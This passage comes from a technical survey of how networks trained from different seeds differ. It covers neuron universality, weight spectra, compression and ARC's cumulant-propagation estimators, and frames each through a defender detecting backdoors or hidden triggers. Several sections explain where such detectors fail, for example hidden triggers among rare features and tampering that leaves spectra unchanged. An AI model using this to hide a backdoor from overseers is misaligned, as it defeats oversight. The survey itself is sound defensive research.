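Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) then rejected the explanation itself in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. They repeated the set-up with 128 seeds and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, apart from the trivial case of the sign. Instead, they found neurons that respond to sets of related reorderings, called cosets. A typical one is active only when, for example, object 1 is not in position 5 of the result. Five objects and five positions give 25 such facts, which together identify any reordering. Removing all the neurons that did not fit this description left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks.

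Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both earlier groups had described individual neurons correctly but had not fully explained how the neurons work together. They proposed a fuller explanation and tested it on 100 new runs, with a program that uses the explanation to prove a lower limit on a network's accuracy. The program proved at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time it takes to check every input, but it could prove nothing for roughly half of the networks.

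All of these networks were almost perfectly accurate, and their neurons had the properties described in the earlier papers, but many of the unexplained networks combined their neurons differently. In some, a quantity that should have been the same across neurons varied. These networks had higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had reached a worse solution. Others lacked some of the neurons that the full mechanism requires. Separate runs can therefore learn different mechanisms even when the networks give almost all the same answers and have similar neurons.

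The new account also explains why some members of the family are more common. The standard representation needs at least 25 neurons, while another of the same dimension needs at least 100. The main network that Chughtai and colleagues studied had only 128 neurons. The fewer neurons a representation needs, the more often the 50 seeds learned it.

Three groups of researchers gave three explanations of essentially the same networks, so a disagreement between papers doesn't show that separate runs learned different mechanisms. Experiments that alter a network may not show which explanation is correct either. When Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network that the coset explanation could not fit, the results still supported that explanation.

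### Neurons shared between language models

No one has completely explained a language model, so researchers compare parts of models across seeds. Gurnee and colleagues ran 100 million tokens of text through five GPT-2 models that differed only in their seed, and looked for neurons that respond to the same tokens. For each neuron in one model, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the others. They then subtracted the correlation obtained after randomly mixing the other model's neurons, and called a neuron universal if the average difference exceeded 0.5.

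In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) counted as universal, compared with 4.2% in the small GPT-2 and 1.3% in a Pythia model with 160 million weights. Many universal neurons had clear roles, such as responding to words that start with a particular letter, to medical text, or to a comma just before the current token.

The cut-off of 0.5 is arbitrary, and the share depends heavily on it. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) used a similar method on five small GPT-2 models. They found that 11.3% of neurons were universal with a cut-off of 0.4 and 2.4% with 0.6. With 0.5, the share rose from 4.7% a quarter of the way through training to 5.7% at three quarters. Switching off the universal neurons changed the models' predictions far more than switching off the others, with the largest effect in the first layer.

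The models may work similarly even if few of their neurons are universal. One model might represent a concept with a single neuron and another with a combination of several, which this method would miss. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work, mostly on image models, which found that separate runs can learn the same low-dimensional subspaces even when their individual neurons don't match.

### When circuits appear

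A circuit is a small group of connected parts that performs a recognisable task. For example, induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next. van der Wal and colleagues found that all sizes and seeds of the PolyPythias began to give non-random answers at around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. Earlier studies had found induction heads forming after about 2.5 billion tokens, and several other circuits emerging in Pythia models between 2 and 10 billion. The similar timing suggests that the circuits appear at about the same point in every run. This evidence is indirect, because it relates the timing of test scores to circuits that other researchers found in other runs, rather than comparing circuits between seeds.

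*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) made a more direct comparison by mapping how the attention heads of four small language models relate to different kinds of token. The maps had very similar large-scale structure, including a separate fin-shaped region for spacing tokens. They differed in detail, and the researchers, who had examined only one seed closely, did not know why.

A circuit may appear at the same point in every training run but in a different part of the network. The location matters more than the timing to a defender who monitors a particular attention head. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) examines timing and location separately across nine Pythia runs, for heads that help distinguish the meanings of ambiguous words.

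### Retraining the tool instead of the network

Researchers often study language models with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to represent the model's activations as combinations of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Retraining the autoencoder with a different seed can produce different features, even on the same language model. Comparing these features measures the autoencoder's stability, so it doesn't show how the language model itself would vary between seeds.

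In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) measured how consistently autoencoders of many sizes learn the same features from two fixed text-embedding models. About 70% of the features in dictionaries with roughly 4,000 entries had matches in all five larger dictionaries, which had up to 131,072 entries. Pairs of autoencoders trained on different kinds of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features.

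Comparing two language models through sparse autoencoders requires a baseline, which is the share of features that two autoencoders trained on the same model have in common. If that baseline is 70%, and autoencoders trained on two different models share 65%, most of the mismatch could come from the autoencoders. If autoencoders trained on different models share only 20%, the models themselves probably differ, or at least represent their features differently.

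Peng and colleagues' theory also predicts that autoencoders find the most common features first and rarer ones only as the dictionary grows. A feature that responds to a hidden trigger would probably be among the rarest, so even a very stable autoencoder could miss it.

### What a detector could carry over

A detector that reads a particular neuron, or a fixed direction in a network's activations, will generally fail on a network trained from another seed, because neuron order is arbitrary and runs may use different features. If two networks for addition modulo 59 each used five of the 29 distinct frequencies, chosen at random, they would have none in common about 36% of the time. In those cases, a detector built around one network's frequencies would detect nothing in the other.

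A search procedure transfers better between runs. In the addition networks, a Fourier transform finds whichever frequencies a run has learned, and in the permutation networks, a researcher can test each neuron against every possible type of coset. Such a procedure requires researchers to know the family of possible solutions in advance, which they do for a few mathematical tasks but not for deception or most of what language models do. Universal neurons might help researchers line up two language models, although only a few per cent of neurons are universal.

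A defender who instead treated anything unfamiliar as suspicious would get too many false alarms, because normal runs also differ from one another. Wu and colleagues' program failed to verify about half of a set of accurate, untampered networks. In the GPT-2 models, at least 94% of neurons had no close counterpart at the usual cut-off, so the lack of a counterpart would not distinguish a neuron that existed only because of a backdoor.

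## Statistical regularities in trained weight matrices

Networks trained from different seeds may have weight matrices with similar overall statistics even if they have few neurons in common. Most research has focused on the spectrum, the set of singular values of a weight matrix. Reordering a layer's neurons doesn't change the spectrum, so researchers can compare runs without matching neurons.

### The spectrum of a random matrix

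Every matrix W factors as USVᵀ. S is diagonal and holds the singular values. The columns of U and V are the singular vectors, and within each matrix they are perpendicular unit vectors. W maps each column of V to the corresponding column of U, scaled by the corresponding singular value.

Before training, the entries of W are independent random numbers. Suppose W has n rows and m columns, with m no larger than n, and its entries have mean 0 and variance σ². If W is large, nearly all its singular values lie between

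ν₋ = σ(√n − √m) and ν₊ = σ(√n + √m)

and their density follows the Marchenko–Pastur law:

P(ν) = √((ν₊² − ν²)(ν² − ν₋²)) / (πσ²mν)

A 1000 by 1000 matrix with entries of variance 1/1000 therefore has singular values from 0 to about 2, and roughly 13 of them exceed 1.9. The result is the same whether the entries come from a normal or a uniform distribution, because the law depends only on their variance.

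Suppose that training adds a rank-one component s·uvᵀ to this matrix, where u and v have length 1. The component maps the input direction v to the output direction u, scaled by s. By a standard result in random matrix theory, it produces an outlier near s + 1/s if s is above 1, and no outlier otherwise. A component of strength 2 produces a singular value near 2.5. One of strength 0.5 leaves the largest singular value at about 2, and the corresponding singular vectors contain almost no information about u or v.

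A component below this threshold can still have a large effect. When the input is v, the random part of the matrix produces an output along u with a standard deviation of about 0.03. A component of strength 0.5 adds 0.5 to that output, or 16 standard deviations. Anyone who knows u and v can detect it, but a defender who looks only at the singular values will miss it.

### Outliers and heavy tails

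Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney compared trained networks with the Marchenko–Pastur law in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). In older and smaller networks, they found a random-looking bulk, sometimes with a few outliers. In modern networks, the spectrum faded out gradually, with no clear upper edge. They called this a heavy tail and described it by a power law, in which the density of the squared singular values λ is proportional to λ^(−α). If α is 3, doubling λ reduces the number of values above it by a factor of four.

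Their follow-up paper, *Traditional and Heavy-Tailed Self Regularization in Neural Network Models* (2019), speculates that all large, well-optimised networks have heavy tails. *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* (2019) analyses 7,500 weight matrices from image classifiers, reports heavy tails in nearly all large pretrained networks, and associates a smaller α with better generalisation. Researchers in this line of work later came to accept an α between 2 and 6 as the sign of a well-trained layer.

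The exponent α is fairly stable across seeds. In *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026) trained 100 digit classifiers with six weight matrices each. In the first five matrices, α averaged between 4.1 and 4.8, and the reported errors imply a standard deviation between runs of only 0.25 to 0.39.

The tails of weight spectra may not follow a power law. In *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022) tested eight spectra from image classifiers and ruled out a power law in six. They conclude that the exponent α is a heuristic summary of a spectrum rather than a property of its tail.

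Thamm and colleagues also ran several tests of randomness on the bulk. One concerns the gaps between neighbouring singular values. With the average gap scaled to 1, the gaps s in a random matrix have a density close to

(πs/2) exp(−πs²/4)

Under this formula, fewer than 1% of gaps are smaller than a tenth of the average gap, compared with nearly 10% for points scattered independently. The gaps in every trained layer tested were consistent with the formula. The entries of most singular vectors also looked like draws from a bell curve. Only the vectors belonging to the largest singular values clearly departed from it, which suggests that what these networks had learned was concentrated in those singular values and their vectors.

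Transformer weight matrices have informative directions at both ends of their singular value spectrum. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) found singular values above the Marchenko–Pastur range in many matrices of BERT, Pythia and Llama models, and below it in some. The corresponding singular vectors overlapped strongly with the main directions of variation in the layer's inputs. Attention output matrices, however, usually stayed close to the prediction for random matrices.

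Staats and colleagues then deleted a tenth of the singular values at a time. In the feedforward layers of Pythia, deleting the smallest tenth harmed predictions more than deleting a tenth from the middle. A small singular value can carry information because it makes the layer suppress a particular direction. In BERT, deleting the smallest values before fine-tuning on a question-answering task made little difference to the final accuracy, but deleting them afterwards reduced it sharply. Staats and colleagues warn that such pruning could also undo a model's alignment training, though they tested only task performance.

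### Where heavy tails come from

Trained networks don't have enormous individual weights, so such weights can't explain the heavy-tailed spectra of their weight matrices. Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025), in *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*, use this fact to reject explanations that would make individual weights heavy-tailed too. They also argue that correlations in the data can't be the whole cause, because different architectures trained on the same data have different tails.

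Their alternative is a family of random matrices in which three factors make the tail heavier: correlations in the data, less randomness late in training, and less freedom in the directions of the eigenvectors. For weight matrices, the model predicts a power law with an exponential cutoff. This fits one of Thamm and colleagues' borderline cases, where a truncated power law described the tail better than a pure one. But the model assumes an idealised optimiser, so a good fit doesn't establish that real training works this way.

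*From SGD to Spectra* (Olsen, Fatehmanesh and colleagues, 2025) instead derives the power-law tail from the noise in stochastic gradient descent. In its equations, the squared singular values move randomly while repelling their neighbours, and eventually settle into a distribution with this tail.

Heavy tails can also develop without noise. *Dimension-Corrected Hitting Times for Heavy-Tailed Spectral Emergence in Neural Optimizer Dynamics* (2026) describes experiments in which networks learned to imitate another network without gradient noise. Large steps of gradient descent or Adam first created an outlier in the spectrum and later a heavy tail. One run might develop the tail at step 5 and another at step 190, yet both could finish with similar exponents, so it is hard to infer from the final spectrum how training proceeded.

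The spectrum also depends on the optimiser. In an imitation task in *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks* (2022), gradient descent left the spectrum unchanged, stochastic gradient descent added one outlier, and Adam produced a heavy tail. The Adam network generalised best, and the directions in its tail lined up with those of the network it was imitating. Because the learning rates and batch sizes differed too, the comparison doesn't isolate the optimiser's effect.

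### Predicting accuracy from weights alone

Simple statistics of a network's weights can predict its accuracy. *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020) used 120,000 small image classifiers trained on four datasets. Predictors given only a few statistics of each network's weights explained more than 98% of the variation in accuracy. They could also rank networks by accuracy when those networks were trained on a dataset not used to fit the predictors.

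Such a collection contains good and bad training set-ups, which makes prediction easier. Runs that differ only in their seed are much harder to tell apart. Jordan's CIFAR-10 classifiers, for example, barely differed in true accuracy, so there was almost no variation to predict.

Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, derive a score from the last layer's spectrum. With the scale chosen optimally, it is

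½ log(arithmetic mean of λ / geometric mean of λ) + constant

where the means run over the squared singular values λ. A lower score should indicate a better network. The score is lowest when all the singular values are equal, so it doesn't simply reward heavy tails. The derivation assumes a regression task and a last layer that fits the training targets exactly.

The score's rank correlation with accuracy was −0.71 across a large set of image classifiers, −0.66 across six Pythia models and −0.77 across six Qwen3.5 models. With only six models, a random ordering would do at least as well as the Pythia result about 9% of the time and the Qwen3.5 result about 5% of the time. The score did not work for vision transformers or for networks that randomly switch off inputs to the last layer during training. Wilson and colleagues also followed two image classifiers through training and found that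 the score's correlations with test loss were 0.93 and 0.98. They set the scale using the point in training where test error was lowest, so the calculation depended on test data.

Mason-Williams and colleagues dispute that these statistics measure quality at all. Rescaling the neurons of a ReLU network can make the weights in a matrix arbitrarily large or small without changing the function the network computes. Rescaling doesn't affect the exponent α, but α failed other tests. When they held the singular values fixed throughout training, networks with α near 5, 11 and 19 all reached about 90% accuracy, compared with 96.8% for ordinary training. In GPT-2, replacing a layer's weights with random ones often barely affected performance but moved α far outside the range from 2 to 6. They attribute the usual values of α partly to standard methods of initializing weights.

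These experiments don't rule out a correlation among normally trained networks, because ordinary training never fixes the spectrum or replaces a layer. They matter more to a defender who suspects tampering, since an attacker can make such changes. Detectors that use weight statistics therefore also need to work on networks that ordinary training would not produce.

### What compression finds

Developers often store each weight in 16 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent (the nearest lower power of two), and seven for the trailing digits. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025) measured the information in each part for recent language models. The exponents carried about 2.6 bits of information, while the signs and trailing digits were close to random. Lossless compression can therefore shrink these models by about 30%.

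The exponents of trained weights very consistently cluster in a few values. *ZipServ* (2026) found 2.57 to 2.74 bits of exponent information in three language models from different developers, and *To Compress or Not?* (2025) reports 2 to 3 bits across language, image-generation and multimodal models. *ZipServ* also found that a short run of consecutive exponents covers an average of 97.1% of the weights across 3,875 weight matrices.

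Random numbers also have low-information exponents, so these are not a sign of learned structure. According to *LCT* (2026), random numbers drawn from a bell curve and rounded to the same format have 2.545 bits of exponent information. The weights of one language model with 8 billion weights had 2.58 to 2.70 bits. About 57% of draws from a bell curve are between half and twice the standard deviation in size, a range that two exponents can cover.

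This kind of compression also ignores how weights relate to one another. Shuffling all the entries of a trained matrix would destroy the network but leave these information measurements unchanged. The starting weights can all be reproduced exactly from one short seed, but compression based only on how often each exponent occurs cannot exploit this.

### A shared low-dimensional subspace

In *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) propose that networks with the same architecture use largely the same few directions in each layer, whatever their training data or starting weights. To find these directions, they stack the weights of many models, subtract the average, and keep the directions that account for most of the remaining variation. They then project a model's weights onto those directions and measure how much of its accuracy remains.

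The two largest collections contain about 500 models each. One consists of LoRA adapters for the language model Mistral-7B. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains fewer parameters by keeping a pretrained matrix fixed and adding to it the product BA of two thin matrices. Sixteen or fewer directions per layer captured most of the variation among the adapters. The other collection consists of vision transformers. Projecting the weights of five new transformers onto 16 directions reduced their average accuracy from 91.3% to 87.8%.

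Many of these models are related. The adapters all modify one pretrained model, and the collection also includes 50 fine-tuned copies of a Llama model. The vision transformers are unfiltered downloads from a public repository, so many of them probably share pretrained ancestors too. Kaushik and colleagues also acknowledge a weakness in the LoRA result. Different pairs of matrices B and A can have the same product, so the shared directions may partly reflect how training splits the product. The result may not extend to full fine-tuning, because Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that the two methods leave very different structure in the singular values and vectors.

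Across unrelated training runs, every ordering of the neurons in a hidden layer is equally probable, so the covariance of the weights leaving that layer, calculated over all seeds, must stay the same when neurons swap places. The covariance matrix therefore has equal variance in every direction except possibly the one that gives every neuron the same weight, so it has no small set of preferred directions. *A Night at the LLM Zoo* (2026) notes that neuron order is also a problem for methods that generate new weights, and avoids it by branching all its models from one partly trained network.

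Kaushik and colleagues tested nine ResNet-50 image classifiers trained from scratch on different datasets. They projected each of five models onto directions built from the other eight. The projected networks averaged 77.9% accuracy, compared with 81.0% for the originals. But the analysis covered only the shapes of the networks' filters. The nine numbers in a 3 by 3 filter correspond to positions in the image, so reordering neurons doesn't change their arrangement within the filter. Each projected model also kept about 2.1 million coefficients of its own. Most layers in a standard ResNet-50 have 1 by 1 filters, which are single numbers that the method reproduces exactly. The test therefore shows that separate networks reuse filter shapes, which is a much weaker finding than a small subspace shared by all their weights.

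They also tested 20 generators of 3D shapes trained from scratch, fitting directions across the collection and keeping enough of them to retain 95% of the variation. Their theorem gives conditions for estimating a shared subspace accurately but doesn't prove that a small one exists. *Position* (2026), which argues for treating weights as a kind of data that AI can generate, calls the evidence for shared subspaces "still preliminary".

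### Why looking random is not enough

A proof that treats weights as random usually requires that they be independent, or at least that their dependence on one another be known exactly. Estimators that assume random weights have the same requirement when they average over the values the weights could have taken. Tests on one matrix at a time can't establish that the requirement is met.

For example, let W₁ be the 1000 by 1000 random matrix from the start of this section, and let the next layer's matrix be W₂ = W₁ᵀ. Each matrix on its own is random and passes every test of its spectrum and singular vectors. If the two were independent, the sum of the diagonal entries of W₂W₁ would be about 0, with a standard deviation of 1. The actual sum is about 1,000, so an estimate that assumes independent layers would be off by about 1,000 standard deviations.

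Real networks have similar dependence between layers. Mason-Williams and colleagues replaced one layer at a time in their 100 trained digit classifiers, using either that layer's own starting weights or a fresh draw from the same distribution. The table gives the average accuracy loss in percentage points.

| Layer replaced | Own starting weights | Fresh random weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.9 | 86.9 |
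| 2 | 6.3 | 86.7 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 86.6 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 87.4 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 87.0 |
| 6 | 7.0 | 86.8 |

Resetting layer 4 of the trained network to its starting weights lowers accuracy by 1.4 points, while replacing it with a fresh random draw lowers accuracy to chance. No statistic of that layer alone can reliably distinguish the starting weights from the fresh draw, since both are equally random. The results differ because the other layers adapted to the particular starting weights during training. A proof that averaged over layer 4 as if it were independent of the other layers would therefore describe the networks with fresh draws, which perform at chance, rather than the trained network.

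Staats and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 with its first two layers frozen at their random starting values, and it reached 46% accuracy. When they removed singular values from those two layers until 80% of the total was gone, accuracy fell to chance. The same treatment lowered a normally trained network's accuracy from 53.5% to 50%. The frozen layers contained no learned information, but the later layers depended on their fine details.

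Weights that look random can also hold learned information. Thamm and colleagues give the example of a network that learns to copy another network with random weights. A perfect copy's weights would look entirely random, even though training had determined all of them. They also trained a network so that its weights changed very little. Its spectrum barely changed, yet the network reached 50.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Restoring the second layer to its starting weights reduced accuracy to 42.3%, so the small changes in that layer contributed to the network's performance.

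Passing a test also means little if the test can't detect small departures. A layer with 512 singular values has 511 gaps between them. At the usual 5% significance level, the test Thamm and colleagues applied to these gaps would detect a departure only if the observed and predicted cumulative shares differed somewhere by at least about 6 percentage points. A change confined to one or two singular values would be far too small to detect.

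Subtracting the starting weights from the trained ones makes learned changes easier to see. When Thamm and colleagues did this for the network whose weights had barely moved, they found a random-looking bulk plus a low-rank part that carried relevant information. A defender needs the seed or a saved copy of the starting weights to do this subtraction. Mason-Williams and colleagues had the starting weights for Pythia-1B but not for GPT-2, so they could restore layers to their starting values only in Pythia-1B.

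## Estimation methods for random weights and their extension to trained ones

Before training, a network's weights are independent random numbers. If such a network is wide, researchers can now estimate its average output with less computation by analysing the weights than by running the network. ARC developed these methods as a step towards estimating how often a trained network would do something catastrophic.

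### The matching sampling principle

The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on N random inputs and average the results. The expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by N. Sampling is of little use for rare events, because a failure that occurs on one input in a billion will probably not appear in a million samples.

Knowing how the network works could reduce the number of samples needed to estimate a small probability. ARC gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Measuring the combined probability by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ inputs. Someone who knew the conditions could measure each one separately, with about 3 million inputs in total, and multiply the results.

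The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that analysis of this kind can always do at least as well as sampling. Its average-case form is that for any architecture and level of precision, some "mechanistic" estimator matches the accuracy of sampling with the same computation, on average over random weights.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, a mechanistic estimator must deduce its answer from the network's structure, without assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs, and a rough analysis of its weights suggests an average output of 0. If the output is 1 on all 100 inputs tried, sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator gives 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, unless it has a structural reason to expect the same output on other inputs.

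For trained networks, ARC proposes a "train and explain" form. As before, T(s) stands for the weights that training produces from seed s. For every training procedure T, there should be an explaining procedure E that uses the same seed, takes about as long as training, and produces an explanation E(s) of the network. E can follow training step by step, and people need not be able to read the explanation. An estimator G then receives the weights and the explanation, runs for about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network, and satisfies

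mean of [G(T(s), E(s), c, ε) − A(s, c)]² ≤ ε² · mean of V(s, c)

A and V are the true average and variance of the network's output over random inputs. Both means are taken over the seed s and c, a randomly chosen question about the network. Without c, the explanation could contain the answer.

This claim is about the average over the trained distribution, so it gives less assurance about any one network than sampling does. Suppose that networks typically fail on 1% of inputs, and that the estimator may use as much computation as 10,000 samples. Sampling would typically be off by about 0.1 percentage points on each network. An estimator that is exact for 999 seeds in 1,000 and off by about 3 percentage points for the remaining one would also satisfy the inequality.

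ARC also conjectures a worst-case version, in which a suitable explanation exists for every possible setting of the weights. This version does not cover how to find the explanation.

### Cumulant propagation

ARC's main result so far concerns random weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied fully connected networks with n neurons in every layer and no biases. The weights are independent Gaussian draws with mean 0 and variance 2/n, and the inputs are standard Gaussian. The algorithm takes the weights of one particular network and estimates its average output over random inputs. (The infinite-width theory mentioned earlier usually does the reverse, and describes how the output for a fixed input varies over random weights.)

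The algorithm never runs the network on an input. Instead it describes the neurons in each layer by their cumulants, which are statistics of increasing order. The first-order cumulants are the neurons' means, and the second-order ones are their variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are zero for a Gaussian distribution, so they measure how far the neurons' values depart from one. Cumulant propagation goes as follows:

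1. Start with the inputs, which have mean 0, variance 1 and no covariances. All their higher cumulants are zero.
2. At each weight matrix W, update the cumulants exactly. A list of means μ becomes Wμ, and a covariance matrix Σ becomes WΣWᵀ. A cumulant of order k involves k copies of W.
3. At each activation function, approximate the function by a few polynomials suited to Gaussian inputs, called Hermite polynomials, and use them to estimate the new cumulants up to some maximum order K.
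4. Repeat for every layer, and return the estimated means of the outputs.

For example, the input to a first-layer neuron has mean 0 and variance close to 2. Treating this input as Gaussian gives an average ReLU output of about 0.56. The estimated mean input to a second-layer neuron is therefore about 0.56 times the sum of its incoming weights.

The approximation at the activation function works because different neurons are almost uncorrelated. The covariance of two first-layer neurons is the sum, over the n inputs, of the product of their weights for each input. Because the weights are independent with mean 0, positive and negative products mostly cancel. The sum has a standard deviation of 2/√n, so the correlation between two neurons is typically about 1/√n, or 0.06 at width 256.

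If the neurons' inputs Zᵢ and Zⱼ are Gaussian, their covariance after the activation function φ is

Cov(φ(Zᵢ), φ(Zⱼ)) = Σ (1/k!) aᵢₖ aⱼₖ Cov(Zᵢ, Zⱼ)ᵏ, summed over k = 1, 2, 3, ...

where the coefficients aᵢₖ come from the Hermite polynomials. Each successive term contains another factor of the small covariance, so the algorithm can drop all but the first few terms. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, however, and this does not shrink as the network gets wider. The algorithm therefore handles cumulants in which a neuron appears more than once separately and more precisely. When Wu and colleagues removed this correction and a related one, widening the network no longer reduced the error.

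### How it compares with sampling

At a fixed depth, the expected squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ. Tracking higher orders takes more computation because there are nᴷ cumulants of order K. For K of 3 or more, Wu and colleagues found a compressed way to store them that makes the algorithm about n times faster.

Their theorem covers polynomial activation functions and a fixed number of layers. For a network of width n, the faster algorithm reaches a squared error of order ε², averaged over random weights, in time of order n/ε². Sampling takes time of order n²/ε², so the algorithm is faster by a factor of order n. The theorem requires ε² to be at most of order 1/n², which at width 256 is roughly the precision that 65,000 samples would give. It doesn't specify the constants, so the speedup at any particular width has to be measured.

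Wu and colleagues compared the faster algorithm with sampling on ReLU networks of width 256, using about 17 billion samples per network to establish the true averages. For the same number of arithmetic operations, the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and between 10 and 100 with four. With eight, it did worse than sampling when it tracked fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons are based on operation counts rather than running time, and ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that the current code is often slower than sampling in practice.

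Depth seriously limits these methods. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error, relative to the output's variance, is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ for L hidden layers. Going from two layers to eight would then raise this bound by a factor of 64 for K = 3 and 256 for K = 4. In 2026, ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd opened a public competition to find better algorithms. The warm-up round used networks with eight hidden layers, and the best entries mostly combined third-order cumulant propagation with small trained networks that refined its estimates. The organizers then raised the number of hidden layers to 32, where the existing methods do poorly.

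The method's advantage is greatest for rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a threshold function, so that the average became the probability of a neuron's input exceeding 3. They compared third-order cumulant propagation with 5,695 samples, which need a similar amount of computation. Sampling does worse than guessing zero when the probability is below about 1 in 5,700. Cumulant propagation's relative error was below 30% when the probability was about 1 in 570,000, and it beat all the alternatives tested for probabilities down to nearly 1 in 57 million.

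This is encouraging for a defender who worries about rare failures, but this rare event is relatively easy to estimate because a neuron's input in a wide random network is nearly Gaussian and low-order cumulants describe its tail well. A hidden trigger would be rare for a different reason, namely that a particular part of the network responds to it.

The estimates are also differentiable, so gradient descent can use them in place of a loss measured on samples. Wu and colleagues tried this by training a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, both with four hidden layers. The method worked, but slightly less efficiently than stochastic gradient descent. They suggest the estimates may become less reliable once the smaller network is partly trained.

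### When neurons become copies

Suppose 256 neurons each have mean 0 and variance 1, and a neuron in the next layer adds them with a weight of 1/16 each. If the 256 neurons are independent, the sum has a variance of 256 × (1/16)² = 1. If they are all copies of one neuron, the sum is 16 times that neuron's value, and its variance is 256. With Gaussian values, the probability that the sum exceeds 3 is 0.13% in the first case and 43% in the second.

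Much weaker dependence also matters. If every pair of neurons has correlation ρ, the variance of the sum is 1 + 255ρ, so a correlation of 0.01 raises it from 1 to 3.55. Correlations in a random layer of this width are typically larger, about 0.06 in magnitude, but they have little effect on the variance because their signs vary and they cancel. Small correlations are therefore not enough to justify the independence assumption.

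An algorithm that tracks covariances would compute this sum correctly, even for exact copies. It would become inaccurate at the next activation function, because the terms it drops contain powers of covariances that are no longer small.

Variables can also be dependent without their low-order cumulants showing it. For example, suppose five random signs are each +1 or −1, and the fifth is the product of the other four. Any four of them are independent, so the five signs have the same cumulants up to fourth order as five independent signs. Yet all five equal +1 with probability 1/16 instead of 1/32. ARC expects specific high-order cumulants to become much more important in trained networks, and there are far too many high-order cumulants for an algorithm to track them all.

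Training can produce neurons that are near-copies of each other. In the deep linear networks discussed earlier, each weight matrix approaches a matrix with a single non-zero singular value, so all the neurons in a hidden layer become multiples of the same quantity. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a public collection of small trained networks, includes one that reads ten numbers in turn. At the end, one of its neurons approximately holds the largest of zero and all ten numbers, minus the last number. Another holds the same quantity computed without the ninth number, so the two values differ noticeably only when the ninth number is the largest, which happens in about one sequence in ten.

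### Structure versus randomness

Wu and colleagues say their method has good guarantees only at initialisation. For partly trained networks, they suggest treating the weights as a structured part, which training has selected to lower the loss, plus a random part. They borrow this idea from Terence Tao, who described a similar division in number theory.

ARC compares the plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, and the inductive step would be an algorithm that updates an explanation after every step of gradient descent. The explanation might list the high-order cumulants that the estimator should track. It might also describe a structured distribution over weights from which the actual weights look like a typical draw.

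Compression is one way to find such a distribution. Suppose a layer has 256 neurons, all with the same incoming weights from 256 inputs. The weight matrix has 65,536 entries, but one row of 256 random numbers and an instruction to repeat it are enough to describe it. Independent draws would almost never produce such a matrix, but it is typical of matrices made by drawing one row and repeating it. An estimator that assumed this second distribution would correctly treat the neurons as copies.

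The hope is that any structure that could mislead an estimator also makes the weights compressible. An estimator that works for incompressible networks could then work on the compressed description. An ARC researcher relates this to an object's "sophistication", roughly the length of the shortest program that specifies a set in which the object is a typical member. A random string can't be compressed, but its sophistication is low, because "a random string of this length" describes everything important about it.

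The structured distribution would differ from the trained distribution. It would describe one run's network, including features that other runs lack, such as the particular frequencies a modular-addition network learned.

The training code and seed are a short, exact description of any trained network, but recovering the weights from them means repeating the whole training run. ARC therefore wants descriptions that a computer can expand quickly, perhaps alongside shorter ones that take longer. ARC also acknowledges that a network might begin by scrambling its weights with a function that is hard to reverse, and then use the result in the rest of its computation. The estimator might then need a compressed description of the scrambled result instead of the weights themselves.

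ARC wants to build the explanation during training because the structure may be impossible to extract afterwards. Most cryptographers believe someone could scramble a finished network so thoroughly that efficient analysis of its weights would reveal nothing beyond its behaviour. Fast defences face this obstacle in the backdoor game.

A defender who downloads a network without a record of its training therefore doesn't have the explanation that the "train and explain" principle is meant to provide. Weights that an attacker edits after training are no longer T(s), so the accuracy guarantee doesn't apply to them.

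The estimator may also have to rely on the explanation without checking it. In ARC's example, a training procedure tries many random settings of the weights and keeps one with an unusually high average output. An explaining procedure with access to this search could report that the average is unusually high, but could not give a short proof of it. ARC considers this acceptable because the guarantee covers the explaining procedure as a whole. A defender would therefore need to know that the explanation came from that procedure.

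### Attempts on trained networks

The simplest trained case ARC has studied is a network with one very wide hidden layer. Its first-layer weights stay random, and training changes only the second layer. In its 2025 account, ARC did not expect cumulant propagation to work even here. Training can set the second-layer weights so that many small high-order effects add up instead of cancelling, in which case the low-order cumulants may not be the largest.

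ARC instead proposes approximating the value entering the output neuron's activation function by a high-degree polynomial in the inputs. The explanation would contain the polynomial's coefficients, which ARC believes an algorithm could learn alongside the weights. The estimator would calculate the value's cumulants from an infinite sum of products of these coefficients. When the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, there is enough time to approximate this sum by brute force. For hidden layers that are merely large, ARC had made partial progress but did not yet have a complete algorithm.

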